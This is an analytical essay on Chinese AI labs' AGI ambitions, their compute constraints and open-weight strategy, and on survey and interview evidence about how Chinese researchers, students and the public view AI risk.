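DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, rarely speaks in public. His fullest account of the company's aims comes from a closed meeting of almost four hours on 20 May 2026 with investors in DeepSeek's first funding round. A transcript leaked in July and spread quickly on Chinese social media. Software produced it from a recording, and DeepSeek hasn't confirmed that it is genuine. 李 and 温 (2026) reported in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* that an institutional investor in DeepSeek vouched for the contents, while DeepSeek didn't answer their questions.

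The gist is therefore probably right, but the exact wording is unreliable. In the English version published by The Low Down, a Momentum Works newsletter, an investor asks about coding agents that reach the "MILES/office level". "MILES" and "office" are probably mishearings of Anthropic's Mythos and Opus, although the newsletter's editors think "Miles" is the name of DeepSeek's training software.

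Liang told the investors that DeepSeek puts AGI ahead of revenue. By AGI he seems to mean a system that can do almost everything people can. He said that discussing how DeepSeek would make money would have been a waste of time at any point in the previous three years, because nobody could foresee where the technology would go. He described products for consumers and businesses as by-products of the research. DeepSeek won't work on video generation, which he considers a good business but irrelevant to how intelligent a model can become. If progress stopped, he said, DeepSeek could put all its effort into selling API access, which he thought would support a listed company.

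He sees AI progress as a series of stages. Language models came first, then models that reason step by step, then agents. The next stage is *continual learning*, in which a model keeps learning from experience after training, as a person does. He expects that such a model could research and build its own successor. Robots come last, once AI can help design them.

Liang already judges new models by whether they speed up DeepSeek's own work, and he called this the fastest route to AGI. He expects no single moment of take-off, but thinks progress may become non-linear as AI accelerates AI research, which amounts to recursive self-improvement (RSI). He acknowledged that this is still far off. He said that nobody has found a method of continual learning that really works, and that AI is useful to his researchers only when it works alongside them. About half of DeepSeek's core researchers were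 spending their time labelling data.

Liang attributed the gap with the United States to compute, and said that differences in talent and model quality follow from it. DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two, according to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026). Liang believed that the largest American models use about 800 billion parameters per token, compared with tens of billions for the largest Chinese ones. He said he would need 50,000 Nvidia GB300s, which are Blackwell chips, or 200,000 Huawei 950s to train a model as large as the American ones.

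American companies don't publish their parameter counts, but if Liang's figure is right, so is his complaint. Trained on the same 33 trillion tokens as DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a model with 800 billion active parameters would take

6 × (800 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations.

At the speed DeepSeek reached with V3, 20,000 chips would take about nine months to do this, leaving none for research or customers. His claim that even 50 billion yuan (US$7.4 billion) wouldn't pay for such a model is harder to accept, because 50,000 GB300s would cost $3 billion at an assumed $60,000 each. He was presumably also counting the cost of running the model, or the higher price of chips that Chinese companies can't legally buy.

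He was vague about the size of the lag, putting it in a single answer at 12 months, 12 to 18 months, 6 to 12 months and finally two years. He added that DeepSeek was working with a twentieth of the Americans' compute. He hoped to cut the lag to six months and then three. Most outside testers had already put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind.

Liang had a reason to stress how badly DeepSeek needed chips, since he was talking to the people paying for them. But he depended less on his audience than most founders do, because he supplied about two-fifths of the round himself. Tencent contributed 10 billion yuan and the state AI fund only 1 billion, according to a bilingual transcript from the newsletter Sinocism. He also said things that didn't help his pitch, such as that more money wouldn't speed up the data labelling.

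ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* quotes Liang as saying that the big internet companies need Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek does, because DeepSeek can "acquire some noncompliant chips". That remark could do him real harm in Washington. After the leak, Liang was unhappy about reports that he had admitted relying on Nvidia and trailing the Americans, according to a Bloomberg story cited in 윤 (2026), *“인재아닌 자원 격차” ‘딥시크’ 창업자 발언 유출에 모금 중단*. His reaction suggests that he had spoken more freely than he would have in public.

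### The odds of a Chinese lead

Four months before Liang's meeting, several of his competitors discussed the race at the AGI-Next summit, which Tsinghua University and Z.ai held in Beijing on 10 January 2026. The moderator, Li Guangmi, asked four panellists how likely it was that the world's most advanced AI company would be Chinese in three to five years, and what that would require. Only one gave a number, according to the abridged translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*.

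| Panellist | Chance of a Chinese lead | Main obstacles | Reasons for hope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen | 20% | American labs have 10 to 100 times the compute and use much of it for new research | Scarcity may lead to models and chips designed together; younger people take more risks |
| Yao Shunyu, Tencent, formerly of OpenAI | "Quite high" | Chipmaking machines, a weak market for business software, too few risky bets | China quickly copies and improves on what others discover; plentiful electricity |
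| Yang Qiang, Hong Kong University of Science and Technology | No number, but optimistic | Companies' reluctance to pay | China came late to the internet and still built world-leading apps such as WeChat |
| Tang Jie, founder of Z.ai | No number | A research gap, especially in company labs | A bolder generation and a better business climate |

Lin called the question "dangerous", since speakers at such an event aren't supposed to be discouraging, and he gave his number only when pressed. He added that 20% was already very optimistic. His audience would have liked a higher figure, so he probably wasn't understating the odds. He explained that serving customers took most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a huge share of its compute to the next generation of models.

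Yao's "quite high" is vague. Earlier in the discussion, Li had asked him which company was most likely to lead the next big change in how people build AI, and Yao had answered OpenAI. The two answers are compatible if he thinks China will take an idea from OpenAI and do it better, which is how he explained China's strengths in manufacturing and electric cars. He thought the deeper problem was cultural. He said Chinese researchers will readily take on something as hard as pre-training once others have proved that it works, but they hesitate over questions such as continual learning, where nobody knows whether an answer exists.

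Tang was the most pessimistic about the present. In his talk he said that the release of strong open models had led some people to think China had overtaken America, but that the gap might be widening because the Americans keep most of their best models closed. Test results from later in the year don't show a clear widening before the autumn. Still, he very likely meant what he said, because his company had listed on the stock market two days earlier and he had a strong reason to tell its new shareholders the opposite.

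### Why the labs publish their weights

Liang gave his investors several reasons for publishing DeepSeek's weights. He said the company has no written rules or performance targets and holds together because its staff share a vision, which requires openness. He also thinks AI could eventually account for a tenth of the economy, and that any company trying to keep that much for itself would fail. He believes restraint makes DeepSeek more likely to reach AGI.

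He also argued that openness costs DeepSeek nothing, as long as its prices stay low. DeepSeek sets its API prices to earn back the cost of its machines in ten months. Liang expects an Nvidia chip to last about five years, or 60 months, so the machines earn six times what they cost. This is presumably the source of his "six times profit" figure. Anyone can download the weights and sell the same service, but Liang believes that even Alibaba's and Tencent's costs would be several times higher. At DeepSeek's prices, a rival with three times the costs would need 30 months to break even, and one with six times the costs would need the full 60. If DeepSeek tried to earn a hundred times its costs, rivals could easily undercut it.

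The argument works only for a lab that runs its models more cheaply than anyone else, so it doesn't explain why less efficient labs also publish theirs. Liang said that Z.ai opened its models reluctantly, under pressure from competitors. Lin described more modest motives at AGI-Next. He said a junior colleague persuaded him to release Qwen's smallest model because students without much compute could use it for experiments and graduate on time. Phone makers then asked for a model sized between the existing ones.

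Tang defended openness in a July memo to his staff, writing that security comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight, according to Business Standard's *Zhipu founder backs open-source AI as global security debate intensifies*. He also wrote that his company exists to serve national strategic purposes. Shortly before the memo, Reuters had reported that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to the best Chinese open models, so Tang was probably also telling officials that openness serves the country.

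In May, Liang expected DeepSeek to keep releasing even its strongest models openly, because he saw no advantage in keeping them closed. By December, the company reserved the right to withhold future models on safety grounds.

### Z.ai's two-year plan

Tang's memo, dated 11 July and titled "The giant wave has arrived", also set out what he called the Touch High plan. For two years, Z.ai would invest in four areas rather than chase short-term income from AI applications. etnet's *智譜創始人唐傑︰未來兩年戰略性投入四大核心引擎* describes the four areas as follows.

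- *Long tasks*: AI would carry out large engineering projects as well as answer questions.
- *Autonomous agents*: Thousands of agents with different skills would work together without supervision.
- *Full self-training*: AI systems would create new knowledge by competing with each other, and a system could rewrite its own code inside a secure sandbox.
- *Extreme safety governance*: Z.ai would build safeguards to the highest standard to keep the technology under control.

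Tang's definition of AGI is much more demanding than Liang's. He means AI that can produce original knowledge on the level of the theory of relativity. The special investment will last two years, and Tang did not promise to reach AGI by the end of it.

Liang and Tang also disagree about how close self-improvement is. Tang wrote that continual learning was already on the way to being solved, because labs now release new versions within months or even weeks, according to OhmyNews' *즈푸 CEO의 긴급 서한, 무슨 내용이 담겼나*. Liang had said two months earlier that nobody had a working method. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as continual learning, since Tang treats frequent retraining by the developer as nearly equivalent, while Liang wants a model that learns by itself.

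Tang's plan would also need a great deal of compute. He believes that American companies are building clusters of one or two million chips so that their models can train themselves. He cited a Google DeepMind paper for the idea that human-level AI could become superintelligent just by running in enough copies. If 1,000 running copies grew tenfold every year, there would be 100 million after five years. No Chinese lab could achieve that increase with the chips it can now buy.

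Tang wants to stop adding safety features to finished models and instead build human ethics, social norms and national law into the values a model learns in training. The AI would work for human welfare and be loyal to the state's laws. These goals may conflict, since a model can obey Chinese law and still be dangerous to people elsewhere. He also promised money for *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model when it makes a decision, which would help Z.ai check whether the model had learned the intended values.

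OhmyNews puts the planned spending on interpretability at around 10 billion yuan, or about US$1.5 billion. Mint says "billions of dollars". Even the lower figure exceeds five years of Z.ai's revenue at its second-quarter rate, so most of the money would have to come from investors. Z.ai raised $5 billion in September, which makes the spending possible. A published budget or a series of research papers would be better evidence of Tang's commitment than the promise in his memo.

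The memo was nominally for Z.ai's staff, but Tang also addressed it to "partners" who care about the future of AI, and Chinese media published it the same day. Three days earlier, on 8 July, the first group of early shareholders had become free to sell, according to 华尔街见闻's *智谱创始人唐杰发布内部信* (2026), and the company's market value had risen about tenfold in six months. A bold plan could help persuade them to keep their shares. Giving up short-term income from applications also costs Z.ai less than it may seem, because the company can still sell API access, which was bringing in 1.7 billion yuan a year by March.

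Tang held the same position in the autumn. Li (2026) reported in November, in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits*, that Tang had called recursive self-improvement (RSI) a critical path to AGI and warned that it creates new risks for human oversight. Few heads of Chinese labs have linked the pursuit of AGI to these risks so directly.

### Whether Chinese labs are serious about AGI

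Until recently, many American observers thought China wasn't trying to build AGI. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, said on a podcast in December 2025 that the country didn't strike him as very "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI is coming and will change everything. He thanked God for that, but warned that China might take dangerous steps to catch up if it changed its mind late.

Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics disagrees with Ball about Chinese companies, and calls himself an outlier. He told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that DeepSeek and Moonshot both name AGI as their goal and that other labs tell investors about their hopes for RSI. Both could be right, since Ball was talking about the country and Chorzempa about its labs. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Thompson that Xi Jinping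 sees AI as useful to a huge range of industries, and that China's leaders don't see every advance as a step towards AGI.

Popular use of the term "AGI" in China doesn't necessarily reflect interest in the concept. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian looked at "Way to AGI", an online community that claims 8 million members. Among hundreds of documents, she found only two articles about AGI as a concept. Most of the rest taught people how to use AI tools or make money from them. For these hobbyists, AGI is mainly a fashionable word from Silicon Valley, and a Chinese company that puts it in a slogan may be using it the same way.

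In her essay on self-improvement, Qian argues that many Chinese scientists take AGI seriously but expect to reach it by a different route. American labs mostly hope to automate coding and research, while Chinese researchers more often describe systems that improve by acting in the physical world. Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, says a developer would first build a "brain" that understands language, images and physical objects, then give it hands and feet. The system would predict what an action will do, perform it, and learn from the result. Alibaba's Eddie Wu argues that AI can't improve itself indefinitely on stored data, because that data contains only what people have already expressed.

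This loop would be much slower than one made of software, because robots take time to build and to act. Qian also traces the idea's influence on the government. Zheng Nanning, a professor who defines AGI as machines that can act in the physical and social world, briefed the Politburo in April 2025. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 called for China to "explore" paths to AGI and listed robotics among the technologies to encourage. But the plan's executive summary doesn't mention AGI, and Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious".

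The statements from the summer support only one half of Qian's argument, that labs pursue self-improvement without using the American term. One of Liang's investors told him that continual learning is what foreigners call recursive improvement, although the two are different. The other half, the physical route, describes Alibaba and many senior academics better than DeepSeek or Z.ai. Liang puts robots at the end of his staircase because he thinks building an AI that can solve robotics is easier than solving robotics first. He also considers world models, which predict how a physical scene will change, irrelevant to the limits of intelligence. None of Tang's four areas requires a robot. Qian herself notes that the labs have no common plan.

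The difference in vocabulary has also shrunk since she wrote. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Chinese lab leaders now discuss RSI openly, and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called it "a very plain idea". The essay suggests that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Tang is an exception, since he wrote in July that the move from AGI to superintelligence was irreversible.

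The labs' sacrifices are better evidence of their goals than their statements are. Liang has risked a lot of his own money on DeepSeek, and the company did little to keep or charge the many users it gained in early 2025. Those choices are hard to explain if AGI is only a slogan for him. The evidence of a sincere interest in AGI is weaker for Z.ai, which gains more directly from talking about it, and weaker still for companies that have only mentioned it on earnings calls.

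### How the labs and Beijing responded to Mythos

Anthropic's Mythos made the American lead concrete for Chinese labs. The Information reported in June that the model had "spooked" DeepSeek and prompted the company's first funding round. The timing fits that account, since Mythos appeared in April and DeepSeek was planning the round by early May. The round closed in mid-June.

Mythos was probably not the only reason. Liang told the investors that he lacked the compute to train larger models, which would have been true even without Mythos. Reuters also pointed to pressure from well-funded Chinese competitors, in a report The Standard ran as *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. If "MILES" and "office" do mean Mythos and Opus, Liang thought DeepSeek was fairly certain to match Opus in coding but described matching Mythos as only a goal.

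Z.ai responded more aggressively. As an example of a long task, Tang described a model that tirelessly searches software for weaknesses and thinks like a top security expert. This closely resembles Mythos, which Z.ai claimed a month later to have matched. Both labs reacted to a dangerous new ability mainly by trying to acquire it. That ambition isn't reckless in itself, because defenders need such a tool as much as attackers do.

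In September China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI threatens Communist Party rule, infrastructure, data and the military, especially if foreign adversaries exploit it, according to Mint. On that view, falling behind is itself a security risk. In July Xi Jinping had told a national AI conference that AI must always stay under human control. He also criticised countries that put their own security above that of others, a veiled reference to American chip controls. Both men were speaking for the state, so their statements are good evidence of policy and of what a lab can safely say, but not of what engineers believe.

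### What the leaders say about danger

Liang never brought up the dangers of AGI in almost four hours with his investors, according to ChinaTalk's analysis of the leaked record. This is weak evidence that he doesn't worry about them, because few founders would raise the subject while asking for money, and none of the investors' published questions mentioned it. Still, Dario Amodei wrote about the dangers at length while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The difference may be commercial, since Anthropic markets itself as the careful lab and DeepSeek markets itself as the cheap and open one.

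Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, addressed the risks of AGI at AGI-Next by quoting an answer from his company's chatbot, Kimi. The answer was that giving up on AGI would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation, and that fear must not stop progress. Yang was promoting a product, but he chose that answer for a hall full of colleagues. It implies that there is something to fear but includes no plan for dealing with it.

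The closing speaker, Zhang Bo of Tsinghua, was more troubled. He said that people want AI to take on harder tasks but also fear that it could become an independent subject, and he asked how humanity would live with one. He told company heads that they had to consider alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend, and governance, by which he mainly meant controlling the people who build and use AI. He said they needn't think as far ahead as conscious machines. ChinaTalk describes him as highly respected, and as an academic of that standing he was freer than the founders to be gloomy.

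Lab leaders may also have found the subject safer to discuss since November, when the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. The journal didn't call for slower development, but Sheehan called the warning the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to jacquesthibs.

Huawei's chairman, Eric Xu, has said that Chinese developers may need to speed up before they feel the risks. His claim is that people worry once they have built something frightening. This fits Z.ai, whose founder talks about safety more than most and whose models are among China's strongest, but it fits DeepSeek much less well. Huawei also has a commercial interest in faster development, because it sells the chips that would be required.

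Chorzempa told Thompson that he hears a related argument from the labs, which see themselves as fast followers and expect to borrow the solutions that American companies find for alignment and security. Borrowing saves money and has worked well for model design, where the Americans published many of the basic methods. It works less well for safety, because filters that run on a company's own servers are not included in published weights. Safety solutions also have to be adopted before the Chinese models catch up. GLM-5.2 was four months behind in hacking ability, so the Americans would have had to find a solution, publish it and see it adopted in China in that time.

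## Surveys of Chinese researchers, students and the public

Nobody has published a sound survey of what engineers at the leading Chinese labs think about AI risk. DeepSeek polled 85 of its developers and researchers, but it asked them how well V4-Pro writes code. The closest substitutes are international surveys that include many AI researchers educated in Asia, two surveys by a Beijing research centre, and a 2024 survey of students at China's two most prestigious universities. Most people in these groups seem optimistic about AI. But the Asia-educated researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median estimate of 10% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something nearly as bad.

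### Researchers educated in Asia

The longest series of this kind is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which began in 2016. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the 2024 round, but the regional results discussed here come from earlier rounds. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) covers the 2023 round, which surveyed researchers who had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2022. Invitations offering $50 for about 15 minutes' work reached 18,459 working email addresses and drew 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%.

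Respondents estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Researchers whose first degree was from Asia expected this 11 years sooner than everyone else. In a peer-reviewed version of the paper, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published in October 2025 under the same title, this comparison includes 624 researchers educated in Asia and 414 educated in North America.

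The gap was far wider in 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives a median forecast of 28 years (about 2044) for respondents educated in China and 76 years (about 2092) for those educated in the United States. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), based on a 2019 survey, also found shorter timelines among researchers educated in Asia. Its regression implies that they expected to wait about 38% less time than comparable researchers educated in North America.

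Chinese researchers in these surveys expected powerful AI, if anything, sooner than Americans did. That makes it hard to argue from the surveys that Chinese researchers dismiss the danger because they think the technology is a long way off.

The weakness of this argument is how the surveys identify Chinese researchers. They all sort people by where they took their first degree, so the Asian group includes a Tsinghua graduate who works at OpenAI but would leave out a DeepSeek engineer with a first degree from Toronto. "Asia" also includes India, Japan and South Korea, and the 2023 results have no separate figure for China.

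The dates are also unreliable because they depend heavily on how the question is worded. Half the respondents in 2023 gave the year by which machine intelligence would have a given chance of arriving, and they put a 50% chance 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, and their answers implied 34 years. This difference is bigger than the one between the regions, but the regional gap is still informative because Grace and colleagues assigned the two wordings at random.

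### How the question changes the answer

The 2023 survey also asked how good or bad machine intelligence would be for humanity in the long run, assuming that someone builds it. Respondents divided 100% among five outcomes. In a separate question, some also estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the human species. The table shows the median answers in per cent.

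| Outcome | First degree in Asia | First degree in North America |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good, such as rapid growth in human flourishing | 15 | 10 |
| On balance good | 30 | 25 |
| More or less neutral | 20 | 20 |
| On balance bad | 10 | 15 |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 5 | 5 |
| *Separate question:* extinction or similar disempowerment | 10 | 5 |

The Asia-educated researchers were more optimistic that AI would do more good than harm, but they were also more worried about extinction. Someone can hold both views, believing that AI will probably turn out very well but has a one-in-ten chance of ending in disaster. Among all respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. An engineer who says AI's benefits outweigh its risks therefore doesn't necessarily think catastrophe is unlikely.

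The Asia-educated group's two answers are not fully consistent. Extinction is one kind of extremely bad outcome, so it shouldn't be rated more likely than all such outcomes together, especially since only the first question assumes that machine intelligence arrives. The format probably explains part of this. Dividing 100% among five outcomes leaves less for each, while a question about extinction alone focuses people on it. People also tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when fairly few of them change their answers.

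AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey argues that wording made little difference to the overall result. Researchers got four different questions about extinction or similarly bad outcomes, and the worldwide median was 5% for three of them and 10% for the fourth. This agreement supports the rough size of the estimate. But the question with the 10% median was only about people failing to control AI, which is one of several ways AI could cause extinction, so its median should have been no higher than the others. Wording alone can evidently produce a difference of 5 points. The regional medians therefore don't prove that Asian researchers worry more than American researchers, but nothing in them suggests that Asian researchers worry less.

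*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. Grace and colleagues found that researchers in companies were only 61% as common in a sample of people who answered their survey as in a sample of those who didn't. People in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average. Both shortfalls make the survey a poorer guide to Chinese labs, whose staff belong to both groups. They may not have changed the extinction result much, since the median was 5% among researchers in both industry and academia.

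In the same survey, 55% of respondents worldwide thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research, yet 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. Chinese engineers who think the public misunderstands AI therefore share the majority view in their profession, and they may still want more work on safety.

### Two surveys from Zeng Yi's centre

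Zeng Yi, a professor at Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, runs the Center for Long-Term AI in Beijing. His centre has surveyed people inside China, so its results are more relevant than the regional averages. *Survey*, an August 2024 article in China Brief, a journal of the American think tank the Jamestown Foundation, summarises two of these surveys but gives no sample sizes.

The earlier survey, which China Brief dates to May 2023, asked young and middle-aged students and scholars in AI-related fields about "strong AI" (强人工智能). The term covers AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence, so respondents who gave the same answer may have had very different systems in mind. Of those surveyed, 76% thought strong AI was achievable. Most thought it couldn't arrive before 2050, and around 90% reportedly expected it only "after 2120". The 2120 date looks like a mistake, because it would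 make the statement about 2050 redundant and is more than 75 years later than the date that China-educated researchers gave in 2016.

In the other survey, 27.4% of Chinese respondents supported pausing the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and another 5.65% supported a six-month pause on all research into large models. But 90.81% agreed that every large model used in social services should have to follow a framework for ethics, safety and governance. The framework was much easier to support, since it was presented without drawbacks and wouldn't stop anyone's research, so neither result alone shows how much Chinese people care about AI safety.

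### Students at Tsinghua and Peking University

In April 2024, two researchers affiliated with Peking University ran the best-documented survey inside China, collecting answers from 518 of the university's students and 510 at Tsinghua. Chinese labs recruit heavily from both universities, so some of these students may now work on frontier models, but the survey wasn't limited to people who study AI.

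The organisers recruited through "Treehole", an online platform that each university reserves for its current students. They paid each participant between 3 and 20 yuan (US$0.42 to 2.80), and used WeChat accounts and network addresses to exclude outsiders and repeated answers. The 1,028 participants were volunteers who used the platform, so the uncertainty is larger than the margin of error of about 3 percentage points for a random sample of that size.

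The table gives the students' answers in per cent, with the share of American adults who agreed in roughly similar polls from 2022 and 2023.

| Question or statement | Students: agree | Neutral or unsure | Disagree | US adults: agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm for society | 80 | 12.5 | 7.5 | 35 |
| The Chinese government should regulate AI (US polls: the US government) | 85.3 | 8.7 | 6.0 | 55 to 82 |
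| Large-scale AI development should pause worldwide for at least six months | 35.2 | 21 | 43.3 | 51 to 61 |
| AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States | 25.7 | 13.6 | 60.7 | No similar poll |
| AI could eventually threaten the human race | 17.3 | 19.0 | 63.7 | 44 |
| AI will one day be more intelligent than humans | 50 | 17.5 | 32.6 | 67 |

The figures in the article's main text are the ones to use. Its opening summary gives 31% for regulation and 7% for cooperation, apparently because it dropped the digits before the decimal points in 85.31 and 60.7.

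Four in five students expected AI to do more good than harm, and nearly two in three rejected the idea that it could threaten humanity. This is the clearest survey evidence that educated young people in China find the extinction warnings unconvincing. However, the article's comparison with Americans on the threat to humanity is weak. It prints a question about how *worried* students were, reports how many *agreed*, and compares them with Americans who called extinction very or somewhat *likely*. Someone can think extinction is possible without worrying about it.

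The students ranked misaligned AI last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. But American adults also ranked AI last when asked a nearly identical question in 2023, so the students' ranking is weak evidence of a view particular to China. Rankings also don't measure how likely people think each danger is.

Existential risk ranked much higher when students compared it only with other risks from AI. It received the second-most first-choice votes, behind surveillance and loss of privacy, which 26.6% of students put first. When the organisers counted the full rankings, existential risk fell to third, behind misinformation. A minority of students evidently takes it very seriously.

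Most of these optimistic students (60.7%) disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. Some of them may believe that cooperation would make AI safe, while others may expect AI to be unsafe whatever the two governments do.

They were also more worried than American adults about AI's effects on their daily lives. About 49% had little or no worry, compared with 72% of the Americans, who answered the same question a year earlier. The usual finding that Chinese people are more confident about AI than Americans therefore depends partly on which worries a pollster asks about.

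Tsinghua students in the sample, who reported knowing more about AI, were less likely than Peking University students to think it would surpass human intelligence. This may bear on the labs, since it would fit the idea that technical familiarity makes people in China more sceptical, but the two universities differ in many other ways. Among the researchers surveyed worldwide in 2023, those who had thought most about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median 9% chance of extinction, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about them. The first group may have thought more about the subject because they were already worried.

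### The Chinese public

Polls of the general public are even weaker evidence of engineers' views, but they show the opinions that surround them. A 2025 KPMG survey of 47 countries found that 69% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% in the United States, according to a *New York Times* article quoted in New Savanna's *The Chinese are optimistic about AI, no Doomers* (2026). An essay in the magazine Asterisk names the University of Queensland as KPMG's partner. It also reports a similar gap, at higher levels, in Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, where over 85% in China and under 45% in the United States saw AI as more beneficial than harmful.

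The two pairs of numbers probably differ mainly because the questions differ. "Risks" include things that may never happen, while people asked whether AI is "harmful" may judge the AI they already know. Someone who finds chatbots useful but fears what AI might become could call AI more beneficial than harmful and still deny that its benefits outweigh its risks. This would also explain why both countries score higher in the Stanford figures. The polls may also have used different samples, dates and answer options. An option such as "about equal" would lower the share of people who choose benefits.

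Asterisk argues that such polls can't distinguish enthusiasm for AI from a belief that it is inevitable and that anyone who ignores it will be left behind. It cites findings that 95% of respondents were willing to accept AI and 49% believed it would replace jobs. People who expect to lose work to a technology may rush to master it, and polls would count them as supporters. Neither pair of headline figures measures how likely people think an AI catastrophe is.

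### Caution, translation and old data

People in China may hide opinions that could get them into trouble. The student survey was anonymous, but participants had to submit their WeChat IDs to be paid, and the organisers say self-censorship was difficult to control for. They considered the questions on regulation and on cooperation with the United States the most political. Most students gave the answer the Chinese government would have liked on both questions, so the survey may overstate those majorities. Americans also largely support regulation without any such pressure, which suggests that much of the students' support was genuine. The students also named surveillance as their greatest concern, which they probably would not have done if fear had shaped all their answers.

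Censorship can also affect people's opinions before they are surveyed. The *New York Times* article describes how posts about self-driving car crashes disappeared from the Chinese internet. People who rarely see reports of AI going wrong may give honest answers that would have been different if they had known more.

Translation also complicates polls that compare countries. The student survey's organisers couldn't translate "transformative AI" literally, so they used the Chinese for "frontier AI" (前沿人工智能). In English, "transformative AI" usually means AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did, while "frontier AI" means the most advanced models of the day. A student could easily be alarmed by the prospect of transformative AI without being worried about today's models.

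The age of the surveys may matter more than either problem. The regional results for researchers date from October 2023 and the student survey from April 2024, before DeepSeek became famous, before Mythos, and before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Opinions on timing can change quickly, and the expected date of machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of the expert survey. Opinions on danger were steadier, with the median chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The 10% estimate from Asia-educated researchers may therefore be less out of date than their timelines, although none of those years had shocks comparable to those of 2026.

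The political pressure has also changed. In September 2026 the foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's warnings as fearmongering, but in November the party journal *Qiushi* published a warning of its own. Politically cautious engineers now have two conflicting official signals to follow, while cautious students in 2024 had none this clear.

A survey of the labs' own engineers would be difficult but possible. Technical reports often list a model's contributors, so researchers could contact them much as Grace and colleagues contacted people who had published conference papers. To protect the engineers, a surveyor could use a *list experiment*. Half of them would see four harmless statements and report only how many they agreed with. The other half would do the same with those four plus a sensitive one, such as "My company is moving too fast to be safe." If the averages were 2.0 and 2.3, about 30%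 would agree with the sensitive statement, and nobody could tell which ones did.

The method needs a large sample. With 300 engineers in each half and typical variation in their answers, the margin of error would be about 16 percentage points, so the true share in this example could be from 14% to 46%. Only a survey across several labs could give a useful answer, and the companies would probably have to tolerate it.

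## What engineers and scientists say in interviews and fieldwork

Most of the Chinese engineers who have talked to journalists and visitors seem to give little thought to AI catastrophe, while several of the country's senior scientists have warned about it for years. The two groups disagree less than this suggests, because people use "AI risk" to mean different dangers. People in both groups worry about AI that hacks computers, and they disagree mainly about loss of control. Interviews can bring out people's reasons better than surveys can, but they can't show how common those reasons are.

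### Two newspaper reports

For some engineers at China's top labs, "the apocalypse feels like a first-world problem", according to the *Wall Street Journal* report in Mint. The phrase is the reporters' own. They don't name the engineers or their labs, or say how many engineers they spoke to.

Besides AI's immaturity, the engineers gave their own models' lag behind American ones as a reason for calm. This is a weak reason, because a lag of half a year delays a danger by about half a year, and an American lab that lost control of its AI could harm people in China too. Zilan Qian told the reporters that people at American labs may see more dangerous things because AI advances faster there.

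Lily Kuo's *New York Times* article of 27 September, which appeared in Singapore's *Straits Times* as *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), has more named sources. One is Jie Cai, who until recently researched AI safety and human–computer interaction at Tsinghua. The Turkish newspaper *Hürriyet*'s summary of the article quotes him as saying that most people in the local industry and around him disregard the possibility of AI getting out of control. He says the industry is clearly focused on opportunity and innovation.

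Cai is a good witness because a safety researcher would probably notice colleagues who shared his interest. But he is describing other people's opinions, and some of them may have kept their worries to themselves. The other named sources in Hürriyet's summary include a writer, a safety consultant, a cybersecurity executive and a scholar of American politics. The only engineer from a leading lab is represented by one sentence from an online post.

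### Nine days in the labs

The best first-hand evidence from inside the labs comes from a group of American and British writers and researchers who toured Chinese AI companies for nine days in late April and early May 2026. Between them they met staff at DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax, Alibaba Cloud, Xiaomi, ByteDance and several smaller developers. At least four of them published accounts. They mostly attended the same meetings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had gone separately.

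Nathan Lambert, an American AI researcher, wrote in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* that far fewer researchers in China than in America had sophisticated opinions on the long-term social risks of their models. His more philosophical questions confused the Chinese researchers, as if he had made "a category error". They saw their role as building the best model. Lambert at first attributed this to humility, then corrected his article to say that they had grown up in a system that discourages debate about how society should change.

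Many of the people the group met were interns. Kevin Xu writes in Interconnected (2026) that the interns are mostly PhD students in their mid-twenties who stay for a year or two and have full access to the lab's data and chips. Researchers at different labs gave him the same definition of AGI: "when the AI can replace me". They sounded more curious than afraid about this. They agreed that AI should be safe but thought making it safe was the government's job. In July, Chinese labs gave Graylin and colleagues a similarly modest definition of AGI, as AI "smart enough to do human work".

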